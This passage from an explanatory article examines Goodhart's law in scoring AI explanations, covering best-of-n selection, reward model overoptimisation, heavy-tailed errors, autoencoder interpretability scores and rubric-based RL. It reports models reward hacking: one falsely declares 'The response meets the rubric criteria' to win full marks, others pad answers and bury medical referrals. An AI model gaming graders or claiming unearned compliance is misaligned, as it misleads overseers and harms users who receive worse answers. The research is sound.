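The right-hand column also gives the expected score of the highest-scoring explanation. A developer who read that score as a measure of usefulness would think the highest-scoring of 1,000 explanations was 3.24 standard deviations more useful than average, when the real figure is 0.97. Both the shortfall and the gain in usefulness grow with *n*, and the gain is always positive.

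These are averages, and any single choice is uncertain. The highest-scoring of 10 explanations would be less useful than an average one about 32% of the time, and the highest-scoring of 1,000 about 16% of the time. Improving the score can be more worthwhile than generating more explanations. With a correlation of 0.6, the highest-scoring of 10 explanations has an expected usefulness of 0.92, nearly as much as the highest-scoring of 1,000 with a correlation of 0.3.

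The score looks less predictive of usefulness if someone checks it only on the explanations it selected. Its correlation with usefulness is 0.3 across all explanations, but 0.13 among the top 10% by score and 0.10 among the top 1%. Explanations in these groups have similar scores, so other factors account for more of the differences in their usefulness. Statisticians call this restriction of range.

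Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, prove a general version of this result. They treat the score as usefulness plus an error, which may be correlated with usefulness. If the two are jointly normal and usefulness varies more than the error, the correlation between score and usefulness among top-scoring explanations shrinks towards zero as the cutoff rises, but the expected usefulness of those explanations keeps growing. Majka and El-Mhamdi call this benign Goodhart. A weak correlation among the best-scoring explanations therefore doesn't show that choosing by the score has stopped helping.

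### A score that works until someone pushes it

In the extremal case, usefulness can fall. Suppose that an explanation contains an amount *x* of content and an amount *y* of padding, such as reassuring phrases and restatements. A grader cannot tell them apart, so the score is *x* + *y*. A little padding does readers almost no harm, but a lot of it hides the content, so usefulness is *x* − *y*²/8. Padding is also cheaper to produce. A writer with a total effort of *R* can choose any mix that satisfies:

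$$x^2 + \frac{y^2}{4} = R$$

Each extra unit of content or padding adds one point to the score. That unit takes 2*x* effort for content and *y*/2 for padding. If one took less effort than the other, the writer could raise the score by shifting effort towards it, so the score is highest when 2*x* = *y*/2, or *y* = 4*x*. The score is then 5*x* and usefulness is *x* − 2*x*².

| Effort *R* | Content *x* | Padding *y* | Score | Usefulness | Usefulness with no padding |
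|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.31 | 0.25 | 1 | 1.25 | 0.125 | 0.56 |
| 1.25 | 0.50 | 2 | 2.50 | 0 | 1.12 |
| 2.81 | 0.75 | 3 | 3.75 | −0.375 | 1.68 |

Usefulness peaks in the first row. By the third row, the score and the amount of content have both tripled, but the explanation does more harm than good. The last column shows what the same effort would have achieved if it had all gone into content.

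In the jointly normal case, each extra point of score raised expected usefulness by the same amount. Here, expected usefulness rises with the score at first and then falls. This reversal is hard to see in data from low-effort explanations, because the harm from padding grows with the square of the amount. Increasing padding from 0.1 to 3, a factor of 30, multiplies the harm by 900.

Suppose a researcher tested the score on explanations with this mix, and with content spread evenly between 0 and 0.25. The correlation between score and usefulness would be 0.97, yet pushing this score higher would eventually do harm, whereas the score with a correlation of only 0.3 was safe to maximise.

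Manheim and Garrabrant describe two causes of extremal failure. The researcher's model may be too simple, like a straight line fitted to a short stretch of a curve, as in the padding example. Or the relationship between the score and usefulness may change at some point, for example when an explanation becomes too long to fit on one screen. *Embedded Agency* (2019) compares the regressional variant to interpolation and the extremal variant to extrapolation, and describes the extremal variant as harder to anticipate.

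Selecting among existing explanations can also do harm if a few bad ones get top marks. Suppose 99% of a model's explanations are honest. Their usefulness is spread evenly from 0 to 1, and each one's score is exactly four times its usefulness. The other 1% sound authoritative but mislead the reader, with a usefulness of −1, and the grader gives them all 5. Across all the explanations, score and usefulness correlate at 0.74.

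| Number to choose from | Chance that the winner is misleading | Expected usefulness of the winner |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 0.49 |
| 6 | 6% | 0.75 |
| 10 | 10% | 0.73 |
| 100 | 63% | −0.27 |

Choosing the highest-scoring of six explanations is clearly better than choosing one at random. But a set of 100 usually includes at least one misleading explanation, and when it does, a misleading one always scores highest.

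### How researchers measured the rise and fall

The best-known curves of this kind come from *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022), which studied reward models. These models learn from comparisons between answers to predict which ones people will prefer. Human comparisons are expensive, so the researchers used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of people. This "gold" model compared 100,000 pairs of answers, and smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, learned from its choices. The researchers then selected answers by a small model's score and checked how the gold model rated them.

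As *n* increased, the gold rating first rose and then fell. It closely followed this formula:

$$R(d) = d(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad d = \sqrt{\ln n - \frac{n-1}{n}}$$

*R* is the gain in the gold rating, *d* measures how far selection has moved the answers from the model's usual output, and *α* and *β* are constants fitted to the data. The researchers developed the formula using results for *n* up to 1,000, and it correctly predicted results up to 60,000. The gain peaks when *d* is *α*/(2*β*) and returns to zero at twice that distance. If it peaked at *n* = 10, for example, it would return to zero at about *n* = 740.

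Larger reward models and more training data both produced better gold ratings. When trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, the small reward models predicted the gold model's choices barely better than chance.

Gao and colleagues point out that jointly normal regressional error could not have caused the fall, because the gold rating would then have kept rising throughout. They think the main cause was extremal. For instance, a reward model might learn from ordinary answers that longer is better, and keep rewarding length after extra length stops helping. In other experiments, they had seen optimised models write very long answers when short ones would have been better.

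These curves show one model's ratings diverging from another's, but they don't measure how much any reader benefited. Gao and colleagues note that the gap between ratings and what people want could cause further overoptimisation.

The rise and fall is also only one possible pattern. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) gives the counterexample of a score that is always too high by the same amount. This score still ranks every output correctly, so selecting by it never does harm. The paper also describes a case involving explanations, in which a prompt change raised a "rationale alignment" score from 23.1% to 80.0% because the output mimicked the expected wording. Precision, the share of reported defects that were real, did not improve.

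*Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) proves that, if the true reward is bounded and the selection method meets certain mathematical conditions, the expected true reward changes direction at most once as selection becomes stronger. Best-of-*n* sampling meets those conditions, so a developer who sees usefulness rise and then fall as *n* grows has no reason to expect it to recover at a larger *n*.

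### What decides whether usefulness levels off or falls

The result of selection depends largely on how often the score is wrong by a very large amount. A distribution is light-tailed if extreme values almost never occur, as with people's heights, and heavy-tailed if they are only uncommon, as with people's wealth.

Suppose the score equals usefulness plus a random error that is independent of usefulness. To reach a score of 10, an explanation with a usefulness of 1 needs an error of 9, while one with a usefulness of 0 needs an error of 10. The table shows how many times more likely the useful explanation is to pass each threshold.

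| Threshold | Normal error | Exponential error | Power-law error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 7.0 | 2.7 | 5.7 |
| 4 | 43 | 2.7 | 2.1 |
| 10 | about 14,800 | 2.7 | 1.3 |

(The normal error has a standard deviation of 1 and the exponential error a rate of 1. The power-law error is at least 1 and exceeds a value *v* with probability *v*<sup>−2.5</sup>.)

With normal errors, a higher threshold favours the useful explanation more and more strongly. With exponential errors, which have a somewhat thicker tail, raising the threshold further doesn't increase this advantage. With power-law errors, which are heavy-tailed, an error of 10 is almost as likely as an error of 9, so a very high score is due almost entirely to luck and is almost no evidence of usefulness.

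El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, analyzed selection by an imperfect score when usefulness is spread evenly between 0 and 1. As selection gets stricter, expected usefulness rises at first. It then levels off if the score's errors are exponential, or falls back to where it would be without selection if they follow a power law. By their rough rule for the power-law case, a score with a 0.99 correlation with usefulness can become counterproductive once a developer keeps fewer than the top 14% of candidates. Keeping only the top 1% safely would require a correlation of 0.99995.

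The result changes if usefulness also has a heavy tail, meaning that some explanations are enormously more useful than others. El-Mhamdi and Hoang find that when the error has a thinner tail than usefulness, the score is an excellent guide to usefulness among the highest-scoring explanations. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) concludes from this work that the outcome depends on how heavy the error's tail is relative to the goal's.

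The other important assumption is that the grader's errors are independent of usefulness. Suppose the errors are zero on average and equally variable at every level of usefulness, but the rare, enormous ones mostly favour the worst explanations. El-Mhamdi and Hoang prove that usefulness can then fall without limit as selection gets stricter. Majka and El-Mhamdi analyse another case where large errors accompany low usefulness, in which usefulness falls to its minimum.

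Surprisingly, expected usefulness in that case falls faster when the tail is thinner. At a high threshold *m*, it is proportional to 1/*m*<sup>*b*−1</sup>, where a larger *b* means a thinner tail. Doubling the threshold cuts expected usefulness to a quarter if *b* is 3 and to an eighth if *b* is 4. How errors relate to usefulness can therefore matter as much as how large the errors are.

El-Mhamdi and Hoang also simulated a recommender system whose designers underestimate how much people's tastes drift towards what they have already seen. Across 100,000 versions of the system, the designers' measure of satisfaction correlated at 0.8 with true satisfaction. The version that scored highest on the designers' measure had a true satisfaction of 986, while the best version had 56,539.

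### Heavy tails and the usual safeguard

Developers who train a model against a score usually add a penalty for moving too far from the original model. They measure the distance by KL divergence, which compares the probabilities the two models give to each output. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves that this penalty may not help if the score's errors are heavy-tailed. A model can then get an arbitrarily high average score while staying extremely close to the original and being no more useful.

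For example, suppose the original model's score exceeds *t* with probability 1/*t*². One output in a trillion then scores above one million, and such outputs score two million on average. If a new model produces them once in 100,000 outputs and otherwise behaves as before, its average score is about 20 higher. Its KL divergence from the original model is only about 0.00015, because so few outputs change. If the tail were exponential, scores above one million would be so rare in the original model that the same change would have a KL divergence of about 10.

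Kwa and colleagues also studied selection by a threshold. If usefulness has a much lighter tail than the error and the two are independent, the expected usefulness of outputs that pass returns to the overall average as the threshold rises. If the error is light-tailed enough and usefulness has no upper limit, expected usefulness grows without limit. "Catastrophic" therefore means that the gain from selection shrinks to zero. Selection can do worse than no selection only if the error depends on usefulness.

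The researchers then tested two reward models, with about 1.4 billion and 7 billion parameters. On 16,000 texts written by a language model, the larger model's scores were roughly normally distributed. Its scores on random strings of tokens were harder to classify, but were also consistent with a light tail. These results are encouraging but indirect evidence, because the researchers measured the tail of the scores, not of the errors. They add that errors and usefulness are probably not independent in practice.

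Most explanation rubrics have a maximum score, such as 5 or 100 points, which rules out enormous errors. Kwa and colleagues note that a bounded score prevents catastrophic Goodhart. Usefulness can still fall, however. In the earlier example of misleading explanations, the score could not exceed 5, but choosing the highest-scoring of 100 explanations was still worse than choosing one at random. A more pressing concern for rubric users is whether the grader's errors favour harmful explanations.

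Researchers have proposed ways to keep the benefits of a large *n*. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) starts from the idea that a reward model fails on outputs unlike those it has learned to judge, so its method lowers the scores of such outputs before selecting. In its experiments, the performance of ordinary best-of-*n* rose and then fell as *n* grew, while the cautious version kept improving. *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* (2026) instead discourages outputs that the original model would rarely produce, and proves that its method's performance doesn't fall as *n* grows.

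Both methods assume that bad outputs with high scores are unusual. If a model often writes fluent but misleading explanations, those explanations will look ordinary, and neither method has an obvious way to catch them.

Results depend on the strength of the search as well as the quality of the score. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) models a system that pursues a proxy containing limited information about the true goal. Under its assumptions, a sufficiently capable system ends in catastrophe unless the proxy contains an astronomical amount of that information. But for any amount, however small, some proxy improves results if the system's capabilities are limited enough.

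### Choosing autoencoders by interpretability score

Researchers can use sparse autoencoders to compare a score with a practical use, steering. To steer a model, they add the direction of one of the autoencoder's features to the model's internal activity to push its output towards a concept. For example, amplifying a feature that responds to cakes should make the model write about cake.

Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025) trained 90 autoencoders on three language models for *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?*, the largest comparison of this kind described here. They used five designs and six levels of sparsity, which is roughly how many features are active at once. For each autoencoder, they averaged the automated interpretability scores of 100 features. They then steered the model with each feature, and another language model gave the resulting text three marks from 0 to 2,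 for containing the concept, following the instruction and being fluent. The steering score is the harmonic mean of these marks.

Autoencoders with higher interpretability scores tended to steer slightly better. Kendall's *τ* was 0.298 (95% interval 0.16 to 0.42), so interpretability and steering scores ranked about 65% of pairs of autoencoders in the same order. The correlation was strongest for the sparsest autoencoders (0.54) and slightly negative, but not significantly, for the two least sparse levels.

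Part of this agreement may come from the method. The model that graded the steered text looked for the concept named in the feature's description, and the interpretability score measures the accuracy of that same description. A wrong description would therefore tend to lower both scores, even if the feature steered the model effectively.

Wang and colleagues then searched for the features that steer best by amplifying one feature at a time, measuring how much this changed the model's confidence in its next word, and keeping the features with the largest effects. Average steering scores more than doubled, from 0.133 to 0.328 on one model, 0.171 to 0.399 on another and 0.142 to 0.289 on the third. Regressional Goodhart probably exaggerates these gains somewhat, because the researchers tried several groups of features for each autoencoder and kept the group that steered best.

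The researchers report that the link between interpretability and usefulness vanished after this selection, with a *τ* of −0.069 and an interval of −0.20 to 0.07. But the first *τ* compared interpretability with the steering score, while this one compared it with the steering gain. The gain is the percentage by which selection had improved each autoencoder's own steering score.

Ranking autoencoders by their percentage gain from selection can give the opposite order from ranking them by their steering scores after selection. Suppose selection raises a more interpretable autoencoder's steering score from 0.20 to 0.40 and a less interpretable one's from 0.10 to 0.25. The more interpretable one still steers better, but it gains 100% while the other gains 150%. An autoencoder that already steers well has less room for a large percentage gain, so interpretability could still predict which autoencoders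 steer best even when *τ* is near zero. The study shows that interpretability did not predict how much an autoencoder would benefit from selection, but leaves open whether it predicted steering scores after selection.

Both comparisons used all 90 autoencoders and the same interpretability scores, so the more important difference between them is the outcome they measured. Restriction of range could also have weakened the link if the researchers had dropped the autoencoders that steered badly and compared only the rest. In the earlier example, keeping only the top 10% of scores cut a correlation from 0.3 to 0.13, even though the relationship between score and usefulness did not change.

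### When other tests disagree with the interpretability score

Wang and colleagues took their interpretability scores from SAEBench, a benchmark that Karvonen and colleagues published in 2025. Its other tests include how well an autoencoder preserves the original model's behaviour and how well its features separate different attributes. Among the 90 autoencoders, different designs scored best on different tests. Interpretability was highest when few features were active at once. Autoencoders with more active features preserved the model's behaviour better, and on some models those with a moderate number also separated attributes better. A developer who chose by interpretability alone would tend to pick a very sparse autoencoder and give up some of these benefits.

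Individual features can have the same problem. In *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, Tian, Tian and Hu (2025) tested whether features respond reliably to what they seem to represent. They showed a language model texts that activated a feature, had it write ten similar texts, and measured what share of those also activated the feature. This share, the feature's sensitivity, had a correlation of only 0.24 with its interpretability score.

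Most high-scoring features responded to more than half of the new texts. Of the 1,347 features with an interpretability score of at least 0.9, 82 (about 6%) responded to half or fewer, and 23 responded to a fifth or fewer. The quality of the new texts does not explain these failures, because people judged 79% of the texts that failed to activate a feature to be indistinguishable from the original examples, compared with 83% for real examples. An error rate of 6% may be acceptable for someone browsing features, but it is more serious for someone who relies on a single feature to detect harmful requests.

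Scores can also mislead when researchers use them to find the features behind a behaviour. Researchers usually rank features by how closely their activity tracks the behaviour across ordinary prompts, then amplify or remove the top ones. Guo, Li and Chen (2026) prove in *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* that such rankings generally cannot determine what an intervention will do, because it can put the model in a situation that never occurs with ordinary prompts.

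In one example, two internal quantities are always equal, and the output depends only on the second. The first predicts the output perfectly, but changing it does not change the output. Causal Goodhart works this way. No amount of further observation would reveal the problem, because the two quantities never differ unless someone intervenes.

Guo and colleagues used four language models to compare two ways of predicting how switching off a feature changes a model's output. One fits a straight line to the feature's past activity and the model's output. The other uses the gradient, which measures how the output would respond to a small change in the model's internal activity. Among features whose removal had some effect, the gradient correctly predicted the direction of the effect in 91% to 97% of cases, compared with 17% to 35% for the fitted line.

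The fitted line did worse than a coin toss partly because the researchers counted a prediction of no effect as wrong. The line used only a feature's activity at the end of the prompt, and many features were active only earlier, so the line predicted that removing them would have no effect.

The choice of score also affected which features the researchers would have picked. On new prompts, removing the features chosen by gradient had a larger average effect than removing those chosen by correlation, for every combination of model and task. The gradient also did better than FDFI, a more sophisticated discovery score, on three of the four models, but FDFI did better on Gemma-2-2B. The gradient describes small changes, so it is less reliable for large ones. When the researchers amplified features to five times their highest observed activity, the actual effect differed from the prediction by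 more than half in most cases.

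## Training a model against a rubric

Training against a rubric can make a once-rare kind of explanation the usual one, because training changes the model, whereas selection only picks from explanations the model already writes. If that kind of explanation scores well only because of a flaw in the scoring, the result is reward hacking, in which the score rises while the quality it was meant to measure falls.

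The usual method is reinforcement learning, in which a model generates answers and an algorithm makes the higher-scoring ones more likely. In coding or arithmetic, a program can check the answer and score it. Rubric-based reinforcement learning extends the method to questions a program can't check, such as why two drugs interact. The studies below trained models on medical, science, writing and chat prompts. None of the studies analyzed explanations separately, but many of the answers were explanations written for users.

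### One step of training

Suppose the prompt is "Why shouldn't I take ibuprofen with warfarin?" and its rubric has four criteria. The model first writes several answers, typically 8 or 16. A grader, usually another language model, then gives a yes-or-no verdict on every criterion for every answer. A formula turns the verdicts into one reward per answer. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, use this one:

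$$R = \frac{\sum_{w_k>0} w_k g_k + \sum_{w_k<0} |w_k|(1-g_k)}{\sum_k |w_k|}$$

Here *g<sub>k</sub>* is 1 if the grader finds that criterion *k* holds and 0 if not. Criteria with negative weights describe faults, so an answer earns those points by avoiding the fault. This invented example has four answers:

| Answer | Bleeding risk (+4) | Reason for it (+2) | Ask a pharmacist (+1) | Says to stop warfarin (−3) | Reward | Advantage |
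|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | yes | yes | no | no | 0.9 | 1.21 |
| B | yes | no | yes | no | 0.8 | 0.73 |
| C | no | no | yes | no | 0.4 | −1.21 |
| D | yes | no | yes | yes | 0.5 | −0.73 |

Each answer's advantage is its reward minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation. Finally, the algorithm adjusts the model's parameters to make answers like A and B more likely and answers like C and D less likely. It repeats this process with other prompts for hundreds of steps.

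Each answer gets a single score, so the algorithm can't reward only the sentences that met the rubric's criteria. If a high-scoring answer also contains a false statement that no criterion covers, the update makes that statement more likely too.

### Credit that stricter graders refuse

Mahmoud and colleagues distinguished two ways this can go wrong. The grader may give credit for criteria that an answer doesn't meet, or the rubric may omit something important.

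To study the first, they trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, on about 12,500 medical prompts and 19,800 science prompts. In each field they trained it once with a weak, cheap grader (GPT-4o-mini) and once with a stronger one (GPT-OSS-120B). Every 25 training steps, a reference panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 graded the model's answers to test prompts, but its grades did not affect the training.

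Their main measure, the exploitation rate, is the share, by weight, of newly credited criteria that all three panel members reject. A criterion is newly credited if the training grader credits it now but did not credit it 25 steps earlier. Suppose four criteria are newly credited, with weights of 4, 3, 2 and 1. If all three panel members reject the second and two of them reject the last, only the second counts, so the rate is 3/10, or 30%.

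| | Weak grader | Strong grader |
|---|---|---|
| Medicine | rose from 39% to 65% | 15% to 21%, no upward trend |
| Science | rose from 63% to 75% | 19% to 28%, no upward trend |

With the weak grader, the training reward kept rising while the panel's reward levelled off. In medicine, the panel's reward rose from 0.25 to about 0.38 by step 250, then fell to 0.36 by step 450. The problem also occurred in larger models, with 14 billion and 32 billion parameters, where the rate again started near 39% and rose by about 25 percentage points.

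A rise during training in the share of a grader's credits that are wrong is better evidence of hacking than the level, because a grader that makes random mistakes also gives false credit. Before training, GPT-4o-mini wrongly credited 10.3% of the medical criteria and wrongly refused credit for 6.8%, judged against the panel's majority. The untrained model met only about a quarter of the criteria, so roughly 36% of the grader's credits were already wrong. The same calculation gives 18% for the strong grader, in the middle of its recorded range, so its rate in medicine could be ordinary error. In science, the recorded rates were higher than the 43% and 17% this calculation gives.

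The panel also may not have been right every time it disagreed with the strong grader. On a separate set of answers that medical and science experts had graded, the strong grader agreed with the experts about as well as the panel members did, and the weak grader agreed with them less.

HealthBench, with its clinician-written criteria, provides an outside check. With the weak grader, the model's score rose from 0.214 to 0.293 by step 200, then fell to 0.277 by step 450. With the strong grader, it reached 0.319 and stayed close to that. By this measure, the model trained with the weak grader still ended better than it started, but it lost about a fifth of its gain when training continued past step 200.

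Mahmoud and colleagues had a model diagnose all 53,447 false credits and sorted them into three kinds, illustrated here with the warfarin question:

- Partial credit (36.0%): the criterion asks for the bleeding risk and the reason for it, and the grader accepts an answer that gives only the risk.
- Implied content (34.6%): the criterion asks for advice to consult a pharmacist, and the grader infers it from a remark that drug interactions can be serious.
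- Loose matching (29.4%): the criterion asks for bleeding in the stomach, and the grader accepts "stomach upset".

The weak grader made about seven times as many of these mistakes as the strong one, but the mix of kinds was nearly the same for both and hardly changed during training. Partial credit was the most common kind, so splitting compound criteria into separate ones might prevent many of the mistakes, although the study did not test this.

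### Answers that claim to be correct

A model can also earn credit by stating that its answer is good. In *OPD Before RL*, Wang, Shi and colleagues (2026) found this in a model trained on science questions in two stages. It first learned to imitate a larger model that could see each rubric and had been told to maximise the score. It then went through reinforcement learning with Qwen3-32B as the grader.

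One prompt asked for a derivation in statistical physics. The trained model wrote a response that described a derivation without giving one, claimed to be at least 7,000 words long, and included the sentence "The response meets the rubric criteria." The grader gave it full marks, but gave only 0.648 to another model's response, which contained actual formulas.

By step 600, a keyword search flagged 75.2% of the first model's answers for remarks like these. The researchers had the same grader mark the flagged answers again, but told it not to credit mere claims of correctness. The model's average score fell from 0.830 to 0.404, so more than half of the original score had depended on the grader crediting such claims.

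The second model had a different first stage, called on-policy distillation. It wrote its own answers and was trained, at each word, to match the next-word probabilities of a larger model that had been given the rubric. After reinforcement learning, the search flagged only 1.7% of its answers, and regrading barely changed its score (0.894 to 0.889). The small drop doesn't rule out other shortcuts, because the researchers regraded only the flagged answers. Answers that used a shortcut without the phrases the search looked for would have kept their scores.

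Wang and colleagues suggest that the first model learned the habit from its teacher, whose answers may have included claims of compliance, and that reinforcement learning then strengthened it. Changing the teacher's instructions did not solve the problem. In a run without the order to maximise the score, the model learned to write outlines that earned credit without the required content.

### A stopping signal from the model's own probabilities

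A developer who could see the panel's score would stop training when it peaked, but three frontier models are expensive to run on every criterion. Mahmoud and colleagues propose a cheaper signal, the self-internalization gap. The model writes ten answers to each test prompt with the rubric in its instructions. The researchers then calculate how probable the model finds each word of those answers with the rubric in view and without it:

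$$\Delta = \text{average log-probability without the rubric} - \text{average log-probability with it}$$

If the averages are −0.8 without the rubric and −0.5 with it, the gap is −0.3. A gap near zero means the model would write much the same answer from the question alone as it would with the rubric.

Within each of the four main runs, the gap and the panel's reward had a correlation between 0.91 and 0.97 and peaked within 100 steps of each other. The training grader's score peaked at or near the end of every run, so it could not be used to tell when the panel's reward had peaked.

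This signal can show that a model has stopped getting better at satisfying the rubric, but not that the rubric is faulty, because it uses answers the model wrote to satisfy the rubric as its standard. With the strong grader, the gap kept closing until the end of training, even though the same panel of judges preferred the untrained model when they worked without the rubric, as the next comparison shows.

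### What the rubric leaves out

Mahmoud and colleagues compared the original model with the one trained by the strong medical grader on 500 prompts. When the three panel models judged with the rubric, they preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts. When the same three models judged without it, they preferred the original on 78.4%. The judges also marked each answer from 1 to 7 without the rubric:

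| | Original model | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 |

The overall mark fell with both graders, but less with the stronger one. In medicine, it fell by about 1 point with the strong grader and 2.3 points with the weak one. In science, it fell by 0.3 and 1.7 points, respectively.

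The likely reason is how the rubrics were weighted. Criteria that reward including something, such as a particular fact, a list of symptoms or a disclaimer, made up 90.2% of the total weight. Criteria that penalise faults made up only 8.6%, and only 3.6% of the total weight was on criteria that required the grader to check that statements were true. During training, the share of inclusion criteria that answers met rose from 27.6% to 42.5%, while the share of listed faults they avoided fell slightly, from 51.6% to 49.6%. The share of disclaimer criteria met rose most, from 25.6% to 60.4%.

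Such a rubric could encourage padding. Suppose an extra paragraph has a 30% chance of meeting a criterion worth 5 points out of 100, and a 30% chance of introducing the answer's first false statement, which would lose 3.6 points. On average, the paragraph gains 1.5 points and loses 1.1, so adding it raises the expected score. One false statement is enough to fail the yes-or-no criterion on accuracy, so further errors don't lower the score.

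The data fit this account, but they are correlational. Answers grew from 2,086 to 5,778 characters during training. Among answers to the same prompt at different points in training, those that met more presence criteria tended to be longer (a correlation of 0.53) and contain more incorrect claims (0.20), but not a higher share of incorrect claims (−0.01). Errors therefore increased mainly because the answers made more claims. Length, rubric scores and errors all changed during training, so they could correlate without one causing another. A direct test would train a model on the same prompts with more weight on faults, which Mahmoud and colleagues leave for later work.

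A comparison with HealthBench, whose rubrics give 76.1% of their weight to presence criteria, is also suggestive. The trained model's overall mark fell by only 0.24 points on HealthBench's prompts. But the prompts differed as well as the rubrics, and the model had not trained on them.

### Whether adding up points is part of the problem

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) instead attributes the same reversal to weighted-sum scoring, which lets a model make up for a missed decision with easy points elsewhere. Telling a worried parent to seek emergency care may be worth the same as reminding them to give fluids, but only the first takes medical judgment.

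The study trained Qwen3-4B on medical rubrics and scored it on coverage and appropriateness. Coverage is the score on HealthBench's criteria for each conversation. Appropriateness is the score on a separate set of criteria that physicians had agreed on, such as whether an answer states an emergency referral clearly. Over three training runs, average coverage rose from 26.6 to 32.1 while appropriateness fell from 54.1 to 26.0. When told "My baby has a fever", the trained model wrote more than 10,000 characters and failed both of the physicians' criteria, including one against burying the referral in text.

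Even before training, the reward favored naming more rubric items over keeping the most important advice. The researchers edited the untrained model's answers to 300 cases and recorded how the reward changed. Naming an extra rubric item without discussing it raised the reward by 7.3 points out of 100. Deleting the most important advice lowered it by 0.9 points, about as much as paraphrasing an answer changed it.

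Their remedy, ProRubric, uses a language model to sort the criteria into two to five groups. A group earns its weight only if the answer meets all of its criteria:

$$R = \frac{\sum_g W_g \prod_{i \in g} q_i}{\sum_g W_g}$$

*W<sub>g</sub>* is the total weight of group *g*, and *q<sub>i</sub>* is 1 if the answer meets criterion *i*. Suppose a rubric has ten equal criteria, and one group contains the referral, the warning signs and the reminder about fluids. The model gets the referral right 20% of the time and the warning signs 50% of the time. Under a weighted sum, going from never mentioning fluids to always mentioning them adds 0.10 to the average reward. Under the grouped rule, it adds 0.3 × 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.03, assuming the verdicts are independent. Once the model always mentions fluids, getting the referral right every time adds 0.12 under the grouped rule, compared with 0.08 under the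 sum.

ProRubric also rewrites each group as a short description and adds a failure clause, such as a delay in urgent care, that cancels the group's points. To separate these changes, the study trained several other versions:

| Reward used in training | Coverage | Appropriateness |
|---|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | 26.6 | 54.1 |
| Weighted sum | 32.1 | 26.0 |
| Weighted sum, half the length limit | 30.4 | 27.1 |
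| Weighted sum, key criteria given more weight | 32.0 | 25.3 |
| Same criteria in all-or-nothing groups | 33.8 | 34.9 |
| Same criteria, one overall mark from the grader | 34.9 | 36.7 |
| ProRubric | 35.0 | 36.8 |
| Weighted sum plus a criterion on appropriateness | 33.7 | 34.2 |
| ProRubric plus the same criterion | 35.3 | 43.1 |

Length alone does not explain the loss. Answers under the tighter length limit were 42% shorter than under the ordinary weighted sum but hardly more appropriate. Grouping the same criteria, with their wording unchanged, recovered about a third of the loss. The overall mark did slightly better, so all-or-nothing scoring isn't essential, and the improvement came from no longer rewarding each criterion separately.

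The table also supports Mahmoud and colleagues' explanation. Adding one criterion, that the answer should address the question, stay in scope and suit the reader, recovered 8.2 points even under a weighted sum. ProRubric alone recovered 10.8 points, and the two together recovered 17.1, so both omitted criteria and additive scoring seem to matter. But the added criterion is nearly the same as the physicians' criteria used in the test, so some of its gain comes from training the model on what the test measures.

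Every version in the table still made the model's answers less appropriate than they were before training. ProRubric adds up points across groups, so extra material can still raise the score, and the model trained with it wrote answers about three times as long as the untrained model's.

The pattern also depends on the subject. Training with a weighted sum lowered the score on four general criteria for appropriateness by 28.9 points in medicine, 11.2 in science and 7.1 in dialogue, but raised it by 16.0 in writing. The researchers do not know why writing improved.

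### Parts that fall while the total rises

A rising total score can also hide a decline on some of the rubric's criteria. *Intra-Rubric Reward Divergence* (Xia, Xu and Shi, 2026) sorted the criteria for chat prompts into five dimensions: instruction following, factual reliability, helpful reasoning, communication style and safety. As the total rose during training, the score for communication style stayed flat. Scores on the conciseness criteria, which made up a third of that dimension's weight, fell steadily.

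The five dimensions overlap, so the researchers also removed from each score the part that the others could predict. After this adjustment, communication style and factual reliability fell during training. The dimensions that rose had much more weight in the rubrics than those that stagnated or fell.

The rubric records these losses, unlike the omissions that Mahmoud and colleagues describe. A developer could see the losses by plotting each dimension separately, without needing a stronger grader.

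### How much depends on the judges

Most of the evidence that training made answers worse comes from language models acting as judges, and some of them may penalize answers simply for being long. Mahmoud and colleagues instructed even the judges without a rubric to score conciseness, and to score a long list with several errors below a shorter, accurate answer. Conciseness scores fell the most. Correctness and relevance scores also fell, so length may not explain the whole decline, but a judge that penalizes length might also lower an answer's other scores because of it.

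*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* shows how far judges can disagree. Two judge models, given no rubric, compared answers from before and after training. In medicine, both preferred the untrained model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro in 65.7% of the pairs it decided and GPT-5.6-luna in 93.6%. In science, DeepSeek-V4-Pro preferred the untrained model in 1.2% of pairs and GPT-5.6-luna in 90.3%. The trained model's science answers were more complete but less focused, and DeepSeek-V4-Pro seems to have rated the extra material as worth the length.

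The size of the fall in appropriateness also depends on the judge. It was 28 points with DeepSeek-V4-Pro as the judge, but 8.2 points on the same criteria with a judge from the same family as the training grader. On HealthBench's own test of graders, DeepSeek-V4-Pro agreed with physicians nearly as well as physicians agreed with one another (0.62 against 0.65). It did worse on criteria about how complex a response should be (0.45 against 0.57), which are especially relevant to long answers.

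MedQA is a set of medical exam questions with fixed answers, so its scores don't depend on a grader's taste. The model trained with a weighted sum averaged 62.6% on it, compared with 65.2% before training and 65.1% for ProRubric. A larger model's score hardly changed. Training therefore seems to have affected how the models wrote answers more than what they knew.

None of these studies gave the answers to patients or students and measured what happened next. A parent would probably be worse off with a 10,000-character answer that buries a referral, but the studies measured only how models rated the answers, either by comparing them or by checking them against certain criteria. These results can show a developer that two scores conflict, but not which one better predicts usefulness.

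### What the remedies achieved

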